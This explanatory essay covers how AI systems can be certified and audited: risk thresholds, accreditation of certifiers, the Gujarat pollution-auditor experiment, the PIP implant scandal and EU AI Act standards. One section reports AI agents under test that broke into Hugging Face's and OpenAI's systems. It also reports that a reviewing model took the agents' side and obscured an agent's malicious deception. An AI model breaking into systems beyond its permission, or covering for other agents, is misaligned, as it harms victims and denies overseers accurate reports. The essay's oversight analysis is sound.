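Boilers have to hold pressure and voting machines have to count votes, but people use the same language model to draft contracts, write software and ask about a rash. A committee could write 1,000 requirements for one of these uses and learn very little about the others.

The harm also depends on how people use the system. If the emergency software misses a heart attack, the error may do no damage in a hospital where a nurse sees every patient anyway, but it can kill in one that sends home everyone the software marks as "not urgent". A certificate for the model would be the same in both hospitals.

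Encryption has a milder version of this problem. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. The flaw was outside OpenSSL's certified module, in code that the FIPS 140 tests did not cover. An organisation could therefore use a certified module and still leak its passwords.

One response is to certify each deployment instead of the model, as Saparning proposes. An application for a certificate would describe the model, its data, the actions it can take, who supervises it, how to shut it down and its intended use. If required evidence were missing, the authority would refuse permission or refer the case to a person, and it could revoke a certificate after a serious incident. The evidence would carry cryptographic fingerprints so that nobody could alter it unnoticed.

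In principle, this supplies several of the six additions. But a fingerprint can't establish that a record was accurate when the company created it. The scheme also requires scores from 0 to 100 for qualities such as "alignment", or how well the system's behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and regulations. There is no agreed instrument for measuring alignment, so a precise threshold would have the same weakness as the 60 g limit measured with the J963 dummy.

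### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even with a perfect measuring instrument, someone would still have to choose the threshold. Suppose 10,000 patients come to an emergency department and 500 of them need a doctor immediately. At one setting, triage software misses 5 of the 500 and wrongly flags 1,000 other patients as urgent. At a more cautious setting, it misses only 1 but wrongly flags 3,000, so many people wait longer. A test can measure these errors, but choosing between the settings means weighing four missed emergencies against 2,000 more false alarms.

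The company has a conflict of interest. Doctors and engineers can estimate how each setting would affect patients, but their expertise doesn't give them the authority to decide how many missed emergencies the public should accept. A legislature has that authority and can delegate the choice to an agency, as Congress did for cars. The Sixth Circuit left the agency's injury limits in place, even though they allowed a chest deceleration of 59 g, which can cause injury.

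Older fields also had long experience to draw on. ASME's first code used a safety factor of five, meaning roughly that the metal could bear five times its normal stress. ASME later lowered the factor to four and then to three and a half as materials and inspection improved. After each change, engineers could see whether more boilers exploded. AI regulators have a much shorter record, and it covers products that may already be obsolete.

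Where people already do the same job, a regulator could start from their performance and require, for example, that the emergency software miss no more urgent cases than experienced nurses do. This seems reasonable, though a flaw in popular software can affect hundreds of hospitals at once, while a nurse's mistake affects one. For some of the most serious risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, there is no ordinary human performance to match.

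Even an agreed limit may be impossible to check. Suppose a legislature decides that a dangerous failure may occur at most once in a million uses. A tester would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is harder to arrange than running that many.

### Starting with narrow tests

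Regulators can begin with narrow tests for narrow uses, where people can recognise a failure and some authority is already responsible for the risk, rather than judge everything a model might do. Car regulation developed this way. In its original 1967 form, Standard 208 only required manufacturers to install seat belts, and nobody objected. The dispute began when the agency moved on to crash tests that needed a dummy.

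For the emergency software, a health regulator could keep a confidential set of past cases and count a patient as urgent if that person died or needed intensive care within a day. Using recorded outcomes would make the test depend less on individual doctors' opinions and bring it closer to the Sixth Circuit's definition of objective. The regulator would set the maximum miss rate after public consultation and could inspect the company's records. Hospitals would compare the installed software's fingerprint with that of the tested version, and an independent panel would hear the company's objections to particular cases. Hospitals could not use a version that failed. These measures would supply all six additions for one use without requiring the regulator to settle what makes a language model safe in general.

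The duty would have to fall on hospitals as well as on companies that sell medical software. Otherwise a developer could label its model "not for medical use" and avoid the test, even if half the emergency departments in the country relied on it.

Narrow tests are less helpful against misuse of a general-purpose model, because people can choose a use that nobody has tested. A regulator could choose a fixed set of hacking tasks and limit how many a model may complete for an unauthorised user. But a developer could train its model to refuse those tasks and others like them, and the model might pass while still helping with an attack the test's designers had not imagined.

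## Who checks the auditors?

Even a narrow test with a clear threshold needs someone competent and honest to run it, and in most audit markets the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The usual safeguard is accreditation. Regulators seldom change who selects and pays auditors, though a large experiment suggests that changing this can make auditors' reports much more truthful.

### How accreditation works

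Most countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for these bodies and prohibits them from selling certification or consultancy.

A certifier that wants accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 applies for a defined scope. Assessors from the accreditation body read its procedures, check its staff's qualifications, examine its files and watch its auditors at work. For example, they might sit in on the audit of the emergency-software company and note whether the auditors ask why the March release exceeded the company's own limit on missed cases.

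The certifier has to correct any problems the assessors find. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the certifier. The accreditation body returns at least every two years and fully reassesses the certifier within five. It can suspend the accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it. In a voluntary market, a certifier that loses its accreditation can still sell certificates, but without the accreditation body's mark.

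Different standards apply to different kinds of assessor:

| Standard | Whom it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certifier audits how the emergency-software company manages its work with AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certifier decides whether the software itself meets a limit on missed cases |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A laboratory measures how many urgent cases the software misses |
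| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | UKAS assesses the certifiers and the laboratory |

Accreditation to certify management systems does not show that a certifier can test an AI model. A law that requires an "accredited auditor" should specify which activity the accreditation must cover, or an auditor with the wrong kind of accreditation could satisfy it.

Accreditation bodies assess one another under international agreements. They charge fees to the certifiers they assess, which creates a milder version of the conflict of interest they exist to control. EU law limits this conflict by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies to compete. Accreditation can show that a certifier is able to do a good audit, but auditors usually know when an assessor is watching and may be less careful when alone with a client.

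### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) supplements the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 with rules for certifiers of AI management systems. It came out in July 2025, months after Amazon announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The final draft from ISO (2025) prohibits a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". Otherwise, the certifier might later have to judge its own work. Its staff can teach public courses with generic material, and during an audit they can point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. In practice, there may be little difference between pointing out a problem and recommending a solution. If an auditor remarks that nobody checks the approvals of new releases,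 the company will probably work out what to do.

The draft's competence requirements cover six areas of knowledge, including AI methods, legal obligations and the client's business sector. They apply to the people who plan the audit, perform it and review the report. No auditor needs to know everything, because a team can combine its members' expertise. For the emergency software, the team would need to understand both language processing and healthcare. The draft describes the knowledge each role requires, but the certifier has to define the exact criteria and depth. An accreditation body therefore needs its own AI experts to judge whether a certifier has set its criteria too low.

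The standard also has a mandatory annex on audit time, which makes it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering shorter audits. In the final draft, the calculation starts from the number of people involved in developing and running the client's AI, then adjusts for various factors. Headcount is a reasonable guide to the complexity of most companies, but it may work less well for an AI developer where a few engineers direct thousands of AI agents.

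Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to their clients' turnover. Insurers might then press certifiers to be careful, much as they did with boilers. But cover for certifying a very large developer could be expensive enough to keep small certifiers out.

### The first accredited AI certifiers

The British Standards Institution, BSI (2025), announced the first UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 on November 17, 2025, although CEPA dates it to January 2026. BSI also held a Dutch accreditation for the standard and added an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). That month, Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported that UKAS had accredited a second British certifier.

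UKAS assessed BSI's technical capability and management system during and after a pilot programme, but it did not test the AI systems of BSI's clients.

In its announcement, BSI mentioned concerns about a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers of AI audits. BSI benefits from these concerns because it sells the accredited alternative. Still, a customer who sees only the words "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" can't tell whether anyone has assessed the certifier.

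### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The European Union has a separate way of approving assessors for compulsory checks. A member state designates an assessment organisation and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which is why the organisation is called a notified body. Some high-risk AI systems need a notified body's approval before the provider can sell them. According to *Recital 126* (2024) of the AI Act, these bodies must meet requirements on independence, competence, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity.

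An organisation can submit an accreditation certificate to support its application, but only the member state can designate it. BSI said in November 2025 that it was being evaluated for this role.

Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies. None appear to have been designated so far for AI in medical devices. Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, argues in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation procedures can't begin until the EU and its member states adopt implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. The requirements for these devices apply from August 2, 2028. That would leave less than two years for member states to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess the devices.

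Team-NB's members already assess medical devices and would rather not go through a new designation, so they have a reason to emphasise the delay. But Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. If only a few notified bodies are ready in time, companies may face long queues, and regulators may be reluctant to suspend a poor assessor that companies depend on.

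### Changing who pays: the experiment in Gujarat

A qualified auditor may still misreport results to keep a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

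The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

Even so, plant operators and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was often less than it cost to take the readings, which suggested that some auditors never took them. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

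The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
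- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. When the agency made unannounced back-checks at a sample of these plants, it found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance with the pollution limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than implausibly low ones. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Plants under that system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

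Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This is good evidence that incentives mattered more than skill or character. But the experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have other evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year, though it doesn't come from random assignment. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

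AI regulators would have to back-check a much larger share of an auditor's work if the auditor had only one large client. When an auditor falsified the results at ten plants, the agency had about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those audits, assuming the checks were independent. At the same rate of checking, an AI auditor who falsified the results for a single client would face only a 20% chance.

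Back-checks would also be hard to interpret because honest laboratories can disagree. In the earlier chatbot example, two careful laboratories could differ by about six points, so a back-check that came out four points lower would prove little. With enough results, a regulator could look for patterns that help tell honest disagreement from dishonesty. A laboratory whose method produces high scores will tend to produce them for every client, while a dishonest one may report suspiciously many scores just above the pass mark.

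### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland approved

The PIP breast implant scandal shows how an approved assessor can fail when it examines mainly what the manufacturer chooses to show. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, was the notified body that approved PIP's quality system.

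TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave the company time to hide the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP's founder later went to prison. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

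In February 2017, the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. However, once a body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect the people receiving the devices, but that national law governed when those people could claim damages from a body that had failed in its duties.

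The duty to react to evidence is sensible, but an assessor who never tests the product is unlikely to find much. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted a few months after the ruling, partly addresses this problem by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the products.

An AI company could substitute one product for another more easily than PIP did. It might submit a thorough, expensive version of its emergency software for assessment and then run a cheaper version for hospitals. The company's documents would describe the approved version, just as PIP's described medical gel. An auditor could find the switch by testing the software unannounced through an ordinary hospital's account, or by comparing the company's computing bills with what the approved version should cost to run. Legislators who want such checks should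 require them explicitly, because the 2017 ruling suggests that courts might not infer them from a general duty to assess.

### Depending on the developer for access

To examine a leading AI model thoroughly, an auditor usually needs the developer's permission, data and computers, whereas an inspector can buy an implant and cut it open. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows how far this dependence can go. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

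METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 worth. The investigators needed so many credits because they relied on AI to do most of the reading, which covered about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long.

OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreed scope also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies. The investigators could publish the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR stated that nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report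 noted otherwise.

This arrangement shows that an auditor who takes no fee can still have a reason to please the company. METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their main conclusions.

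Another problem was that the investigators relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. The model also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no case of the model lying but couldn't rule it out. Impartiality rules mostly cover people and their employers, and would need to cover an auditor's software too.

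In OpenAI's favour, it invited the investigators back twice, gave them more transcripts when they reported gaps, and let nine of its researchers answer their questions at length. But one reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The reader wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

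Most of the dependence came from OpenAI's ability to say no. If a law entitled auditors to the access and computing they needed, the same $400,000 in credits would be a cost of compliance, and OpenAI couldn't respond to a report it disliked by withholding credits next time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

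A legal right of access wouldn't increase the number of people able to use it. Even these experienced investigators needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the data had been put together. Researchers with the right skills can often earn more at an AI developer than at an audit firm, and an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it.

### Conditions for effective third-party assessment

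The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that impartial assessors should face no constraint on what they investigate or how they describe their findings. By this standard, METR's investigation falls short mainly because OpenAI restricted its scope. OpenAI's power to redact also constrained METR, even if OpenAI used it sparingly.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. To avoid these failures, a law would have to direct auditors to the most important risks and harms, and stop companies from using a narrow audit to deflect blame for harms it didn't cover. If a patient dies, for example, the maker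 of the emergency software shouldn't be able to answer the family with a certificate that covers only its record-keeping.

The Center for Democracy and Technology describes a wide range of proposed assessors, including private auditors, a single semi-independent testing organisation, a government agency that approves models, and outsiders embedded in AI companies. Embedded outsiders would learn the most about a company's systems, but they could easily come to see problems as the company does. A government agency could have legal powers to demand access but might struggle to recruit enough experts.

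Private auditors could work under rules like Gujarat's. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a central pool, the regulator would assign auditors at random and pay them, and a second team would repeat part of their work without warning. Random assignment would probably be the hardest part to copy, because if only three teams can examine a leading model properly, its developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them. Illinois and California have written their own rules on auditors' independence and qualifications.

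## How is the European Union basing legal requirements for AI on standards?

The European Union regulates high-risk AI systems much as it regulates lifts and toys. Its legislators set broad requirements, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical details in voluntary standards. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". An auditor could do little with this phrase alone, so the standards have to supply most of the criteria. By late October 2026, the European Commission had approved only one standard for this purpose. It concerns how companies manage quality and doesn't specify how well a system has to perform.

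The act treats a system as high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside approval under another EU law, as many medical devices do.

### From the act to the Official Journal

The Commission begins by sending CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which they can accept or refuse. It sent the first request for AI in May 2023, before the act was final. The current one, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), calls for standards in ten areas. The standards must give technical specifications for Articles 9 to 15 of the act, which cover subjects such as risk management, data and accuracy, and for the articles on quality management and conformity assessment.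 Where applicable, they must also include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". ISO/IEC's drafting rules have a similar requirement, but "where applicable" gives the drafters of the European standards some room to leave out these methods and criteria.

JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. European Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but, according to the Commission, do not write the text. CEN and CENELEC's national members comment on each draft in a public enquiry and normally vote on the final version, although CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows some drafts to skip the vote. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about this work.

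Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the act. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard by publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Article 40 of the act then gives any system that conforms to the standard a presumption of conformity, which an authority would have to rebut. A standard that has not been cited has no special legal effect, even though the Commission asked for it.

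The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Drafters therefore have to add an "Annex Z", which matches the standard's clauses to the act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements that the standard does not cover. A standard may not claim to cover requirements that it addresses only by referring to another standard, so it cannot broaden the presumption by citing other documents alone.

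The Commission also told the drafters not to base their work on an ISO or IEC standard unless it is compatible with the act's purpose and definitions. JTC 21 has had to write several documents from scratch on subjects that international standards already cover, which is one reason the work is slow.

### Ten requests and one citation

The table combines the Commission's ten requests with the main drafts that Luxembourg's government listed in July in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). It also reflects the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated on October 21, 2026. On that date, only EN 18286 had a citation, and the other standards were still in development. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

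| Area the Commission requested | Article of the act | Main document | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Automatic record-keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Information for the organisations that use the system | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
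| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | No separate draft on Luxembourg's list | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

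Auditors most need numbers for accuracy and robustness, which is how well a system copes with errors and unexpected inputs. The draft on accuracy in Luxembourg's list covers computer vision, so it would not help with software that reads job applications. ISO and IEC are developing a separate document on evaluating systems that process language.

Even a finished accuracy standard may not contain a limit like the 2% on wrong rejections. The Commission wants standards to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, but largely by requiring providers to select, declare and measure their own metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to people. Standards have to set metrics and levels for particular kinds of systems only "where justified".

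This leaves much of the decision to the provider. The EU's legislators left the meaning of "appropriate" to standards, the Commission did not ask for a number in every case, and the committee may reasonably conclude that nobody can write one for every use. But a presumption of conformity is worth much less to the public if a provider can get it by giving a good justification for a weak limit.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

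EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. In late October 2025, CEN-CENELEC announced that the public enquiry on the draft would open within weeks, and the finished standard came out in July 2026. The Commission cited the standard on October 14 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It announced the citation on October 19, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported.

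The Commission can cite a standard with a restriction, which means that part of the standard gives no presumption of conformity. Any restriction would appear in the implementing decision, so a company that relies on EN 18286 needs to read that decision as well as the standard.

EN 18286, a management-system standard, gives providers of high-risk systems a much clearer idea of how to meet Article 17 of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) seems to overstate its importance in saying that it "changes everything." Article 17 requires thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the act, procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents and clear responsibilities for managers and staff. The Commission asked for a standard that covers all thirteen.

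The Commission rejected the use of existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for this purpose because the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the act requires. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares the two on six duties under Article 17. BSI found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on three of them: a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities and notified bodies.

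On the other three duties, BSI found only a partial match. ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements for a company's design and testing processes, while Article 17 requires design, verification and validation for each AI system. A company can exclude the standard's controls on data. The standard requires a company to evaluate its own performance, whereas the act requires monitoring of each system after sale. BSI sells services connected with both standards, so it has a commercial reason to present the new one as necessary, but its comparison fits the Commission's explanation.

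If the hiring software began to reject nearly every applicant over 55, a vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should notice and correct the problem, provided its procedures work. Under Article 17, the vendor also needs a procedure for telling the authorities about serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An auditor could fail a vendor that had no such procedure, however the vendor had rated the risk.

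The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, complicates the auditor's work a little. The amended Article 17 requires quality management to be proportionate to the size of the provider, but small providers must still be rigorous enough for their systems to comply. A vendor with ten employees can presumably keep simpler records than one with ten thousand, so the auditor has to decide when simple records become inadequate.

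### What the first standard leaves out

EN 18286 can require a company to have a risk management system because Article 17 lists one, but the detailed specifications for that system belong in prEN 18228. Specifications for data, accuracy and robustness also belong in other standards, and the committee is covering data in prEN 18284. Until the Commission cites standards on those subjects, a vendor could conform fully to EN 18286 and still have no presumption that its training data are representative or that its software rejects few enough qualified people.

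An auditor using EN 18286 could verify that the hiring vendor has a written test procedure, that staff followed it and that someone approved the result. If the vendor tested only applications for jobs that are easy to screen, the auditor would have to rely on the act's broad wording to argue that this was inadequate.

It is also slightly unclear whether EN 18286 confers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. The Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption under Article 40 as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which are in the act's section on requirements for high-risk systems. Article 17 is in the next section, on the obligations of providers. The 2026 amendment added a paragraph to Article 40 about standards that give a presumption of conformity with both sections, so the legislators seem to believe that a quality-management standard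 can confer one. But they did not change the original sentence, so an authority that wanted to challenge a company's quality management could argue that the presumption never applied to it. Most authorities would probably accept conformity with a cited standard as good evidence anyway.

### When a standard replaces an outside audit

The act requires a conformity assessment before a provider sells any high-risk system, but the provider usually performs the assessment itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an official copy of the provision, this rule applies to the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

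Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of the assessment, which is entirely first-party. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the act's requirements, and verifies that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. The provider can then sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on its product.

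The hiring vendor would follow this procedure whether or not it used harmonised standards. Using them would strengthen its position if an authority investigated later. No outside auditor would examine the software before employers started using it.

Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, come under stricter rules. These include systems that identify people at a distance, infer sensitive characteristics such as religion, or recognise emotions, but not software that only confirms a person's identity, for instance to unlock a phone. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a provider that has applied harmonised standards can choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body.

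The provider must use a notified body if the necessary standards do not exist, or if it has applied them only in part. It also needs one for any part of a standard that the Commission has restricted. The Commission can write common specifications to replace missing standards. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

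| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | What difference harmonised standards make |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider | They strengthen the provider's legal position, but the provider assesses itself either way |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | They let the provider avoid a notified body |
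| Biometric system whose provider has not fully applied them, or for which they do not exist | A notified body | They may still help to demonstrate compliance |
| Medical device or other regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires | They sometimes let the manufacturer avoid a notified body |

A provider of emotion-recognition software could not avoid assessment by a notified body by applying EN 18286 alone, because the Commission had cited no standards on risk management, data or accuracy. Once the Commission cites those standards, the provider can avoid that assessment by applying them in full. The provider will also decide, at least initially, whether it has done so. If the accuracy standard lets providers choose their own limits, a company could set a limit, test against it, conclude that it had followed the standard and start selling without any outsider having examined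 its reasoning.

There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. EU law lets manufacturers of many ordinary products assess their own compliance, and outside assessment costs money and takes time. With few or no notified bodies ready for AI, requiring audits of every system in Annex III would create a long queue. A detailed standard also makes a false self-assessment easier to expose, because an authority can compare the company's records with specific clauses.

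But that last advantage depends on the clauses being specific and on authorities having enough staff to check compliance. American regulators still have an independent inspector watch a boiler's pressure test, even though anyone can read the pressure from a gauge. The EU is relying on self-assessment for AI systems whose performance is far harder to measure. Letting a standard replace an audit would be easier to justify if the standard left less to the company's judgement.

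The emergency-department software goes through a different procedure. It is probably high-risk for two reasons, because Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients and because the software is also a medical device. Under the 2026 amendment, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the law on medical devices, which will normally involve a notified body for software of this kind. The notified body would check the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment.

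Some product laws, such as the one on toys, allow a manufacturer to skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 of the AI Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the act's requirements for high-risk systems. Standards covering all these requirements do not currently exist.

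### How late standards moved the law

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. They missed that deadline and told Euronews (2025) the same month that the work would extend into 2026. In June 2025, the Commission nevertheless issued its revised request with a deadline of August 31, which the two organizations also missed. In its request, the Commission acknowledged that the subjects were "technically complex and novel".

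The delay was awkward because the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and companies would have had to meet requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without any agreed way to show that they had. In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), companies would have to comply only once the necessary tools were in place.

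This would have given standards committees considerable influence over when the law began. Companies also have many of the experts on these committees, and some might have seen little reason to hurry. The Parliament and the Council instead fixed the dates in Regulation 2026/1744:

- The rules for systems in Annex III apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned.
- The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

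The EU's legislators cited late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the postponement. Finishing the standards on time might not have been enough to keep the original dates. Still, the episode shows that a law can depend heavily on a voluntary standard before the standard has any legal force. The act did not make compliance conditional on standards, but legislators judged that enforcing it without them would cost too much.

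The remaining standards may still not be ready by the fixed dates. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of its public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft that entered its enquiry in January 2027 would be cited only around the time the Annex III rules begin, leaving companies no time to adopt it first. The Commission's request expires on February 28, 2027, so the Commission may have to renew it. The 2026 amendment also adds to the standards bodies' work by requiring the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers satisfy the AI Act together with the laws on their particular products.

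The delay will have effects beyond the new dates because the act exempts many older systems. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without a conformity assessment as long as it does not significantly change the design. A vendor that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment for years. The exemption suits machines with stable designs better than AI software, which developers update often, and providers and regulators will surely dispute which updates are significant. To settle these disputes, auditors will need records of the design on the cut-off date.

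### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" in place of a standard it has requested. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline, or deliver work that does not comply with the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and no prospect of one within a reasonable time.

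A system that conforms to common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. But a provider of a high-risk system that does not follow the specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This makes common specifications somewhat more demanding than standards, which a company can ignore without proving equivalence if it meets the act's requirements. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

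CEN and CENELEC have clearly missed the deadline for most of the ten areas. The Commission could argue either way about whether the remaining standards will arrive within a reasonable time. As long as drafts are progressing, it has a good reason to wait, since its own officials would find it just as hard to decide how accurate a hiring system should be. They might be quicker, though, because they would not need the whole committee to agree. The legislators listed common specifications among the things that were late in July 2026, so this fallback may not be ready in time either.

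### A code of practice instead of a standard

The act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for these models too, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Developers can choose to sign the code and use it to show how they meet their obligations.

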